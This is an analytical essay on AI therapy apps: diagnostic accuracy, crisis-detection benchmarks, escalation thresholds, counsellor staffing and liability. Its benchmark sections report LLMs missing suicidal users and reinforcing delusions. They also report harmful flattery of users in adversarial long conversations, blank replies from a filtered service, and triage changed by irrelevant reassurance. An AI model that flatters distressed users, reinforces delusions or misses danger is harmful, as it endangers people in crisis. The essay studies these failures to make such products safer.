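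Researchers could start with people who have mild depression and admit those with more severe symptoms only if an independent safety board found that few participants had needed rescuing. In the unmonitored group, clinicians could read conversations as they happened but step in only when the danger passed a fixed threshold, and record every other time they would have done so. This would show how much monitoring contributes to the results without leaving anyone unaided in a known emergency. Participants would have to understand that nobody would respond to less serious problems.

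Recruitment may also be unfair. People with no access to a therapist have the most to gain from the app, but they may agree to go unmonitored because no other care is available to them. Researchers could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing every participant an appointment with a clinician if they get worse, whichever trial group they are in.

Even a successful trial would probably exclude people in immediate danger. An app marketed on its results would have to exclude the same people without research staff to screen them by phone first.

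## Whether software can diagnose and recognise danger on its own

An app with no staff to screen its users has to identify who is depressed, who has some other illness and who is in danger. Software can already make at least one diagnosis alone. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. No doctor reviews the images or the result. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

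### A diagnosis that software can make

IDx-DR decides only whether an adult with diabetes and no known retinopathy has more than mild retinopathy. A clinic staff member takes four photographs. One algorithm checks their focus, exposure and field of view, and the operator learns within seconds whether to retake them. A second algorithm checks for typical damage, such as small haemorrhages, and combines the findings into a yes or no result. The maker locked the software before the main study, so it couldn't change as it analysed more patients' photographs.

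Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse the results of 819. They compared the software with a specialist reading centre, which used wider photographs taken by expert photographers and a scan of the retina's thickness. The software detected 173 of the 198 people the centre graded as having the disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%. Both beat the goals set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. Sensitivity was lower in these clinics, where staff with four hours' training took the pictures, than on a laboratory dataset, where a nearly identical version had reached 97%.

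The software gave no result for another 33 people because their images weren't good enough. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic should refer such patients to an eye specialist. Treating them as healthy would lower the share of diseased people caught from 87% to 83%, below the study's goal, while referring them all would raise it to 88%.

A positive result also leads to a specialist, so a false alarm means an unnecessary eye examination. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR as a way to find people who need referral, with the final diagnosis left to the specialist, and reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. The software isn't designed to find other eye diseases, and it did not flag six of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Still, other makers have followed the same model. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care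 screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a newer system with more than 1,200 patients.

### Why depression is harder

A retinal photograph shows the damage itself, but a depression questionnaire can't distinguish depression from the thyroid disease Goodman wanted to rule out, or from the effects of steroid tablets and some other medicines. People with bipolar disorder may answer the PHQ-9 exactly as Ruth does during their depressed periods. They also have periods of mania, with high energy and little sleep, but the PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks and has no question about earlier mania.

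The PHQ-9 is also less reliable at identifying depression than its accuracy figures suggest. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) pooled individual participants' data from 58 studies. Half of these studies compared the questionnaire with interviews designed for clinicians, who can ask extra questions and use their judgement. Against those interviews, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%.

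Suppose 1,000 people fill in the questionnaire and 100 of them are depressed. It flags 88 of those 100, but also 135 (15%) of the other 900. Only 88 of the 223 people flagged, or about 39%, are depressed. A low score is much more reliable, because 765 of the 777 people it doesn't flag are not depressed.

Later evidence barely changes this result. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to 100 studies and 44,503 people, of whom 10% had major depression. Sensitivity and specificity were both 85%, so about 39% of positive results would again be correct. With fully scripted interviews as the benchmark, sensitivity and specificity in the 2019 analysis were 70% and 84%, and only 33% of positive results would be correct. Levis and colleagues suspect that scripted interviews wrongly label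 some people with few symptoms as depressed. Even the better interviews are an imperfect standard. When interviewers assessed the same patients twice, about nine days apart, agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A maker could raise the cut-off to 15. Then 61% of positives would be correct, but the questionnaire would miss 44 of the 100 depressed people instead of 12. The maker would be unwise to pick a cut-off from its own trial. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the best cut-off in individual studies ranged from 3 to 18. This seems to be mostly because the studies were small, with half including 28 or fewer depressed people.

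People who download a depression app are more likely to be depressed, so a positive result from Ruth's app should be more likely to be correct. If half of the users were depressed, 85% of positive results would be correct at the same accuracy. But the pooled studies left out people recruited because they had symptoms of depression. App users who aren't depressed may be anxious, grieving or physically ill, and the questionnaire may flag more of them.

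An app that can hold a conversation could ask about past highs, medicines and family history, and could request a recent thyroid result. It would also need to detect when the answers didn't support a diagnosis. The FDA's advisers wanted any such product to stop or call a human when it was uncertain, but LLMs estimate their own uncertainty poorly. According to the FDA's minutes, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker told the committee that models can fail to detect that a question is impossible and still express high confidence. A maker therefore has to check, over many cases with known answers, how often the model is right when it reports 90% confidence, rather than rely on the reported figure.

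### When one product diagnoses and treats

Suppose Ruth has undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The app diagnoses depression and schedules activities to treat it. Three weeks later she is sleeping four hours a night, has signed up for five evening classes and feels wonderful. A psychiatrist who heard this would suspect mania, but her depression score has dropped from 14 to 4, so the app records a success and schedules more activities. When she becomes depressed again in the autumn, the app logs a relapse and repeats the treatment it had recorded as a success.

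The app assumes she has depression when it interprets each result, so no result ever contradicts its diagnosis. A doctor can make this mistake too, but the patient may see another doctor, or a relative may describe the five evening classes. Software needs a substitute for that second opinion. It could ask about sleep, spending and racing thoughts at every check-in, whether the score has improved or worsened, and treat a sudden large improvement as a reason to check the diagnosis.

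The same problem affects trials. In its briefing for the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked how researchers could safely test a diagnosis and the treatment that follows from it in a single study, and at what points the product should raise an alert. Patients in such a study could get better even if many of the diagnoses were wrong, as the questionnaire example shows. Of every 1,000 people, the app would treat 223, of whom 88 are depressed and 135 are not. Suppose 60% of the depressed people improve, along with 80% of the others, many of whom were just having a bad fortnight. Then 161 of the 223 get better, or 72%. An app that diagnosed perfectly would treat only the 100 depressed people, and 60% of them would improve. The less accurate app would therefore have the higher improvement rate, and its treatment results would leave out the 12 depressed people it missed.

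To test the app's diagnosis separately from its treatment, a clinician would have to interview every participant, including those the app had cleared, without knowing the app's result. Researchers could then randomly assign the people the app had diagnosed to its treatment or a comparison, and report results separately for those whose diagnosis the clinician had confirmed.

This design raises the same ethical problem as trials with suicidal participants, which is presumably why the FDA asked about doing it safely. An interviewer who found that the app was about to treat a person with bipolar disorder for ordinary depression would have to step in, and the researchers would count the case as a diagnostic failure. They would learn how often the app was wrong but not how much harm its errors would have done.

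### Tests with suicidal and delusional users

An app that gets the diagnosis right can still miss an emergency. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test of how LLMs respond to suicidal users. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they agreed on weighted criteria for a good reply, such as naming a particular crisis service. Three LLMs graded the replies of 25 models against these criteria, and agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

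The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4% of the weighted items, and the median model 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to recognise that the user was in crisis. Replies prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the list of items. Longer replies tended to score higher because they have more room to cover the items, so the scores partly measure length.

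Many models recognised the crisis but did too little about it. When a model met every item on recognition, it still missed at least one item on getting help in 35.3% of conversations. Most of these replies gave some help, and in a sample of 200, only 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point. But the models did little better when the danger was more urgent, scoring 70.0% with users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% with users who were already doing so. One commercial service returned a blank reply in 34.2% of conversations labelled as escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so its filter was apparently triggered more by agitation than by danger.

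Conversations with several turns scored lower than single messages, 68.5% against 74.2%, but they may have been harder. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into harmful replies. They succeeded in 18. The model reinforced psychotic beliefs in 10 and flattered or agreed with the user in a harmful way in 15. These rates don't apply to ordinary users, who don't set out to make a model fail, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

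Delusions are a particular problem for software trained to be agreeable. If Ruth wrote that her neighbour was putting thoughts into her head, a friendly question about how the neighbour did it could make the delusion worse, even if the question contained no forbidden words. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, the researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that LLMs can reinforce delusions, and said that responses to delusional and suicidal prompts were especially unsafe.

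People in danger also speak indirectly. They ask who would look after the cat, or mention that they have stopped opening the post. Software may miss such hints, and ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, also responded inconsistently to descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 14 such descriptions and varied details such as the person's race and sex. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared for only four of the descriptions, and it appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for people who had.

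One case was a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of his message, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on his risk. A maker should therefore test a danger detector with irrelevant good news added to the message, as well as with veiled wording.

### Tests with medical emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues' main test covered triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. They gave ChatGPT Health 60 descriptions of patients in 16 versions each and asked it to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Among cases with one clearly correct level, ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of cases where the patient could have stayed at home, but never recommended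 an emergency department in those cases.

The 52% figure, which got a lot of attention, comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test, of four textbook emergencies including stroke and meningitis, the software made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 17%. The software seems to handle emergencies that are obvious from the start much better than ones that become dangerous as they develop.

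*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticised the test's format, which made the software answer with a single letter and didn't let it ask questions. Under more natural conditions, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points and the models tested recognised ketoacidosis every time. This is a good reason not to read 52% as the risk to an ordinary user. The finding is less reassuring for self-adjusting software, which has to turn a conversation into a definite choice, such as whether to carry on or call someone.

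Other tests suggest lower error rates. *Large language models for late-life depression* scored 90 responses from each of three chatbots to questions about depression in older people. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 responses per model about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of AI triage tools. All three papers date from 2026.

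| Test | Software | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emergencies and minor complaints | ChatGPT Health | 52% of emergencies | 65% of minor complaints |
| Depression in older people | ChatGPT, Gemini, Doubao | 10%, 16%, 22% | 8%, 9%, 11% |
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 8%, 16%, 22% of high-risk cases | 5%, 7%, 7% of all cases |
| Triage in primary care | Various AI tools | 2% to 17% | 8% to 29% |
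| Suicide and self-harm | 25 LLMs in DistressBench | Median model missed 17.5% of weighted recognition items | Not measured, since every user was in crisis |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers defined errors differently and chose cases of different difficulty. In the depression test, for example, even ChatGPT gave a complete response to only 12 of 30 crises, although it rated just 10% of all cases too low. Newer models may do better, but no row in the table supports assuming that a general-purpose chatbot will catch nearly every emergency.

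### Misleading measures of missed danger

Therapy apps often add a separate program, called a classifier, that sorts messages into dangerous and safe. Published results for classifiers need careful reading. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested one on 40 Reddit posts, 30 about a crisis and ten not. The classifier labelled all ten safe posts correctly, so it raised no false alarms. But only 77% of the posts it labelled safe were safe, which means it missed about three of the 30 crisis posts. The paper mistakenly describes this as a slight tendency towards false alarms, which would be the better way to err.

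A large audit can also mislead. *Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 real conversations on the therapy app Ash. Clinicians also reviewed a random 600 without knowing what the software had decided, looking for conversations in which someone mentioned suicide or self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. The paper calculates an upper limit for the rate of these failures using the rule of three, the formula for a sample with no failures, and gets 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations.

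That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a random sample, like spot checks in a supervised pilot, contains few dangerous cases. If only 0.15% of conversations involved danger and the app missed every one, a sample of 600 would have a 41% chance of containing no misses. Ash's users probably mention suicide more often than that, so the audit is better evidence than this example implies. A stronger test would count how many dangerous conversations the app caught out of several hundred that clinicians had independently identified.

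### How sure the software should be before it escalates

No detector is perfect, so the maker has to decide how much suspicion is enough to call a human. The answer depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, C_over the cost of a needless escalation and C_under the cost of a miss. If the software escalates, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over. If it carries on alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_under. Escalating is cheaper when

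*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If missing a danger is 200 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the software should call a human whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. It should therefore call even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong. This threshold holds only if the probability is accurate and calling a human averts the harm. If calling averted the harm only half the time, the threshold would be about 1%.

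The low threshold produces many false alarms because danger is rare. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, of whom 150 are in danger, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector catches about 142 of the 150 and misses 8. It also flags 5% of the 99,850 users who are safe, or about 4,993 people, so only about one alert in 36 is real.

The figure of 150 in 100,000 is realistic for a general chatbot. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This only approximates the number in danger, since some people hide their plans and others describe thoughts they won't act on. A depression app would probably have a higher share of users in danger. If 1,500 of its 100,000 users were in danger, the same detector would raise about 1,425 true alerts and 4,925 false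 ones, so more than one in five alerts would be real.

With 150 people in danger, the detector raises 35 false alarms for every true one. This is acceptable by the formula because each alert carries a 2.8% chance of danger, well above the 0.5% threshold. The table compares the detector with simpler policies, scoring a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 200. In the last row, the app asks everyone it has flagged a direct question about suicide, and the answer is right 90% of the time, both for people in danger and for people who are safe.

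| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 150 | 30,000 |
| Escalate everyone | 99,850 | 0 | 99,850 |
| Escalate whenever the detector flags someone | 4,993 | 8 | About 6,500 |
| Ask flagged users directly, then escalate | 499 | 22 | About 4,850 |

Asking people directly about suicide removes nine in ten false alarms but nearly triples the number of missed cases. It is worth doing if a missed case is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, but not if it is more than about 315 times as harmful. Asking would also work less well than the table shows if people who hint at suicide in conversation deny it when asked.

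So the choice of ratio matters a great deal. It is a judgement about how many people the software may bother, embarrass or frighten to reach one who might die, and researchers cannot determine it by running a trial. A company that pays for the human responders has a reason to choose a low number, while a regulator worried about headlines might choose a very high one and forget that needless escalation also does harm. Someone who gets a call from a stranger after an offhand remark may never confide in the app again.

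Having several responses, each with its own threshold, can ease the dilemma. Asking Ruth directly whether she is thinking of suicide takes her a few seconds. If that is a twentieth as bad as a needless call from a counsellor, the app should ask at a probability of about 0.025%, which would justify asking everyone regularly. Sending the police to her home by mistake is far worse than a needless call. If it is 40 times worse, the threshold is about 17%. These figures assume that each response is equally able to prevent the harm, which overstates the effect of asking directly.

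### What should trigger escalation

Ruth may be safe tonight and still be on the wrong treatment, so the software's maker needs a list of triggers for calling a human, as well as an estimate of the probability of danger. The list below extends the stopping rules that a psychologist might set for Ruth, and researchers would have to test its numbers.

| Trigger | Possible rule for Ruth's app | Reason |
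|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Any answer but "not at all" to the PHQ-9's last question, or a message about suicide, violence or abuse | A miss may be fatal |
| Worsening scores | A score of 20 or more, or five points above her first score | Small rises can add up unnoticed |
| Failed treatment | Two exercises in a row without improvement | The diagnosis may be wrong |
| Uncertain diagnosis | Signs of mania or psychosis, a new medicine, or contradictory answers | The app may be treating the wrong illness |
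| Medical red flags | Chest pain, fainting, sudden confusion or unexplained weight loss | The cause may be physical and urgent |
| Pregnancy or youth | Pregnancy, a birth in the past year, or an age under 22 | Risks differ, and trials in other adults may not apply |
| Silence | Two missed questionnaires, or one if her last score was high | She may have got worse, not better |
| Request for a human | Any request, at any time | She may know something the app doesn't |

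The urgency differs from row to row. Chest pain calls for an ambulance, while two failed exercises call for an appointment and perhaps a blood test. A positive answer to the PHQ-9's last question should be followed at once by direct questions about plans and means, because many people who have thoughts of death are in no immediate danger.

Scores, missed questionnaires and the user's recorded age need no interpretation. The maker can write those triggers as fixed rules that run outside the LLM, so nothing Ruth types can stop the app from acting on a score of 21. Messages about suicide or chest pain do need interpretation, so the app has to rely on the imperfect detectors described above. The maker should test how easily reassurance from others changes the software's response to these messages. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT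 Health's recommendation changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% without the remark. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

Silence is the hardest trigger to set, because most people who stop using an app have lost interest or feel better. In the Mindsurf trial, only about a tenth of the women were still using the app after six months. A company can't phone all the others, but it can combine silence with what it already knows about each user. Suppose Ruth's chance of being in danger starts at 0.15%, a missed questionnaire doubles the odds and a rising score triples them. Either sign alone would leave her below the 0.5% threshold, but both together, if they are independent, raise her chance to about 0.9%, and the app should have someone contact her.

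If Ruth asks for a person, the app should connect her to one without first estimating how likely she is to need it, offering her another exercise or making her explain why. A conversation she wanted but didn't need does little harm, and she may have a reason she would rather not type.

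## Whether a human is reached in time and makes care safer

Connecting Ruth to a person works only if someone is on duty, knows why the app called and can do something about it. According to Scott's slides for the FDA's advisers, a plan for escalating risk might include 988 or instructions on when to notify a therapist. Such a plan still leaves most of the handoff undecided, including how soon the therapist must answer and what happens if nobody picks up.

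### Levels of response

Here is one possible set of responses for Ruth's app. The target times are proposals, and a maker would have to test them.

| Response | Trigger | Who responds | Target time | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan in the app | Passing thoughts of death, with no plan or intent | Ruth, with prompts from the app | At once | The app asks again the next day, then messages a clinician |
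| Message to a clinician | Two failed exercises, a rising score or signs of mania | Ruth's doctor or a clinician the company employs | One working day, or the same day for mania | An on-call clinician phones Ruth |
| Live conversation | Thoughts of suicide with some intent, or any request for a human | A counsellor on duty | Two minutes | The app connects Ruth to 988 |
| Trusted contact | Ruth stops replying during a crisis, and agreed to this step earlier | A friend or relative she chose | 15 minutes | The counsellor tries a second contact, then considers an emergency call |
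| Crisis line | A plan for suicide, or no counsellor free | A 988 counsellor | One minute | The app offers 988's text and chat services and keeps alerting its own staff |
| Emergency services | A suicide attempt under way, or chest pain | An ambulance crew or the police | Call placed at once | Whoever called stays with Ruth by phone and calls again |

A safety plan is a short list that a person writes while calm. It covers their warning signs, things that help, people to call and ways to keep dangerous items out of reach.

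A message that reaches a doctor's inbox at eleven on Friday night may go unread until Monday. The app therefore needs a timer that passes the case to someone else if no one confirms taking it. Referrals also need this confirmation. If the app only displays a phone number, the patient has to make the call and explain everything again. In a "warm" handoff, the first responder stays with the patient until the next one has answered and knows the essentials.

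### How many people it takes

The detector in the earlier example flagged about 5,135 of 100,000 users. At ten minutes per alert, answering them would take about 856 hours, or 107 eight-hour shifts. The OpenAI figure behind the example was weekly, so this calculation assumes that the same number of alerts arrives each week. Keeping five counsellors on duty at all times would cover only 105 shifts a week, and the backlog would grow by about 95 people every week.

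Even 107 shifts would be enough only if each alert arrived just as a counsellor became free. Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which uses the number of calls, their average length and the number of staff. The table applies this formula to the alerts, assuming that they arrive at random at the same average rate day and night, that the time each takes varies around ten minutes, and that nobody gives up waiting.

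| Counsellors on duty | Shifts per week | Average wait | Share waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | Keeps growing | Eventually almost everyone |
| 6 | 126 | 7 minutes | 40% |
| 7 | 147 | 2 minutes | 13% |
| 8 | 168 | Under 1 minute | 4% |

If a counsellor costs $50 an hour, eight on duty would cost about 67 cents per user per week, or $35 a year. A subscription app could afford that, but a free one would need other funding. Busy evenings would require more staff than the table shows.

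A second screening step that asks flagged users directly about suicide, as in the earlier example, greatly reduces the work. It leaves about 627 alerts, which take 105 hours, or 13 shifts, to handle. With two counsellors on duty around the clock, users would wait about a minute on average, and the counsellors would be free much of the time.

The direct question misses another 14 people who are in danger. They are among about 4,500 flagged users who said they were safe, so each of those users has roughly a 0.3% chance of being in danger. Under the earlier formula, that is below the 0.5% threshold for calling a counsellor but well above the 0.025% threshold for asking a question. The app should therefore ask these users again the next day instead of closing their cases.

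A person could do the second screening by reading each flagged message for a minute. If the reader were 90% accurate, like the direct question, the reading and the conversations that followed would take about 190 hours, or 24 shifts. A reader can notice context that a yes-or-no question doesn't capture. But only about one alert in 36 is real, so someone reading one a minute would see fewer than two real ones an hour.

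### Oversight with too few staff

A company could assign two counsellors to work that needs eight and still say that a human is in the loop. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Liran asked Chase Chick how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with inadequate staffing. Chick is chief executive of Gray Sky AI, whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. According to the FDA's minutes, Chick replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be accountable when they can't meet their responsibilities.

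A fixed ratio of staff to users would be hard to set, because the workload depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. In the example, the second screening step cut the workload by almost 90% without changing the number of users. Regulators could set a response time instead. If they required companies to answer 95% of urgent alerts within five minutes, the service in the example would need at least eight counsellors. Companies would also have to report how many users gave up waiting, because otherwise a long queue could look short when people abandon it.

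Staffing also affects where a product belongs on the FDA's risk grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the agency in October 2026 that its measure of consequences should reflect the "presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" and the urgency of the case. This is sensible, but a well-qualified reviewer with 95 people waiting reduces the risk very little. If the FDA gives makers credit for a reviewer, it should ask them to show how quickly that person responds.

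### Response times and referrals

Existing services respond at very different speeds. The US health department reported that in August 2022, the first full month after the crisis line switched to the number 988, people waited an average of 42 seconds, down from two and a half minutes a year earlier. Waits in some states can be longer than the national average, as Jackson's remark about Texas suggests.

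OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT are slower. Since September 2025, when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, trained reviewers have checked the conversation before the company alerts a parent. Wired reported at the launch that parents could expect an alert within hours. That may help a family through a difficult month, but it could come too late for someone in immediate danger.

Many people never use the referral an app gives them. *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform for increasing the use of crisis services* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts a classifier had flagged as a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app had suggested. If the same share of people in the staffing example used a referral, only about 31 of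 the 142 people in danger whom the detector caught would reach a crisis service.

Koko's users often said they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short automated exchange that addressed such obstacles to using crisis services. Several hours later, those users reported 23% more use of crisis services than the others. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and people who had used a service may have been more willing to reply. Still, changing the exchange costs a company almost nothing. Some users who just want to chat might also accept a live chat inside the app, even if they would not phone a stranger.

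Referrals for less urgent care may work better. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, women with the app were more likely than the control group to have seen a therapist recently. They had months to arrange a visit, while someone in a crisis may have to act within minutes.

### Whether the human adds safety

A human who receives an alert can still make the wrong decision, in part because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

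Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

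These were experiments on diagnosis, and the researchers planted the errors, so the rates don't carry over to counsellors reading messages about suicide. But a counsellor who sees the label "low risk" above Ruth's message faces a similar temptation to accept it. One control is to hide the software's rating until the counsellor has recorded their own.

Clinicians also ignore alerts that are usually wrong. According to the FDA's minutes, Bhatt asked Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association about alerts on patient dashboards in lower-risk settings, and Trainum answered that people often ignore frequent alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, since the alerts were often irrelevant.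 But if counsellors dismissed a random half of the app's alerts without looking, they would reach only about 71 of the 150 people in danger.

A company can measure how often counsellors miss emergencies by mixing invented ones into their queue. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The test also keeps staff used to seeing emergencies, which are otherwise rare.

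Evidence suggests that human contact can make people safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) followed 1,640 patients from hospitals for US veterans in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. In some hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and then phoned until the patient had begun further care or no longer wanted the calls. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of patients who got usual care at other hospitals. The researchers didn't randomise the hospitals, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Staff did more than check an alert, so the result supports paying for people who stay in touch with users, but it provides little evidence about employing someone only to approve the software's decisions.

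### When the user can't be found or refuses help

Suppose Ruth signed up with a nickname and a disposable email address. The company can keep talking to her and offer her 988, but it can't send anyone. Requiring her real name would solve this but might drive away people who use the app because it is private. As a compromise, the company could let her start anonymously, then ask for her phone number before she begins treatment for anything more than mild symptoms.

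Even a counsellor who knows Ruth's name may not know where she is. An internet address often gives only a rough area, and sometimes the wrong one. A 911 call normally goes to a centre near the caller, so a counsellor in Ohio who dials 911 about a user in Oregon reaches a centre in the wrong state and has to be transferred. A 911 call from Ruth's own phone is usually better because the phone can supply a more exact location. A 988 call is less help in finding her. In October 2024 federal regulators required mobile carriers to route 988 calls by the caller's approximate location instead of area code, but this doesn't give the counsellor an address.

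If Ruth refuses help, a trained counsellor can often find something she will accept, such as texting instead of talking, or having a friend come over. An app that contacted the police automatically would skip that conversation. Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 491 calls from people at imminent risk in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016). Counsellors got callers to help keep themselves safe in 76.4% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%.

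An unwanted visit can do serious harm. Police may arrive armed at the home of someone who is frightened or psychotic, and the visit may end in a forced stay in hospital. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy compared patients in a Pennsylvania county who happened to be evaluated by doctors more inclined to commit people with those who saw doctors less inclined to do so. Among patients whom some doctors would commit and others would not, involuntary hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months and the chance of a violent criminal charge. These patients were already in the commitment system, so the result may not apply to someone flagged by an app, but a sensitive detector would also flag many borderline cases.

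The software therefore shouldn't be able to send the police by itself. A counsellor should decide, preferably after speaking to Ruth, and should ask for a mobile mental health team where one exists. The Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to count the harm from needless escalation as well as from missed danger. Its example was sending people to seek care they don't need, but the argument is stronger for a police visit.

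Scott's slides listed failing to report a patient's potential harm to others as a hazardous situation. Many states require or allow therapists to warn an identifiable person whom a patient has seriously threatened. Those rules generally apply to licensed professionals, so a company that employs none may have no duty to warn. At the FDA's meeting, Chick responded to a question about quality control by saying that his model relies on clinicians who already work under mandatory reporting rules.

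### Privacy and consent

Escalation means strangers read things Ruth may have told nobody else. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets clinicians share information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. It applies to clinicians, insurers and their contractors, but not to most apps that people download for themselves, so the company's terms may determine much of what happens to Ruth's messages.

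The best time to ask Ruth for consent is when she signs up and is fairly well. The app can ask who may read flagged messages, whether it may use her phone's location in an emergency, and whom to contact. Her friend could get a message that Ruth may need company tonight, without a transcript. The app should ask again every few months, because she may have become afraid of a partner she named as a contact.

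Users who learn that a counsellor may read a message about suicide may decide not to write one. But if the company hides the practice and users find out later, they have reason to distrust other apps too.

### While the person waits

Martin's insulin software can keep him at 40 units until his doctor calls, because that dose is reasonably safe for another day. Ruth's app has no equivalent dose, but it can stop changing her treatment and switch from an LLM to short messages that clinicians wrote in advance.

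The app should tell her truthfully whether anyone is coming and how long it will probably take. It can ask whether she is alone, whether she has already hurt herself and whether she can move away from anything dangerous. If she says she has hurt herself, the app should switch to an emergency call without waiting for the counsellor. Her safety plan and the 988 button should stay on the screen. If she closes the app, the counsellor should phone her.

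The counsellor needs a short summary containing the message that caused the alert, the patient's recent scores, her answers since the alert and what she has agreed to. Scrolling through six months of chat would use up the two minutes.

Some companies may be tempted to protect themselves by closing the account of anyone who mentions suicide. On the night she disclosed the most, Ruth would lose her treatment, her records and perhaps her only regular conversation. She might reasonably conclude that she shouldn't have said anything. The distress some people reported when Ash left the UK suggests that sudden endings can hurt even users who aren't in a crisis. If the app is no longer suitable for Ruth, the company should keep her safety plan and check-ins available until a clinician has seen her, even if the appointment is six weeks away.

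### Who is responsible for a failure

Suppose Ruth comes to harm after writing that she wants to die. If the detector missed the message, whoever built it is at fault. If the detector worked but one counsellor was covering a queue meant for eight, the organisation running the service is to blame. A counsellor who had time to read the alert but closed it unread shares the responsibility. If Ruth talked to a competent counsellor and refused every offer of help, perhaps nobody is at fault.

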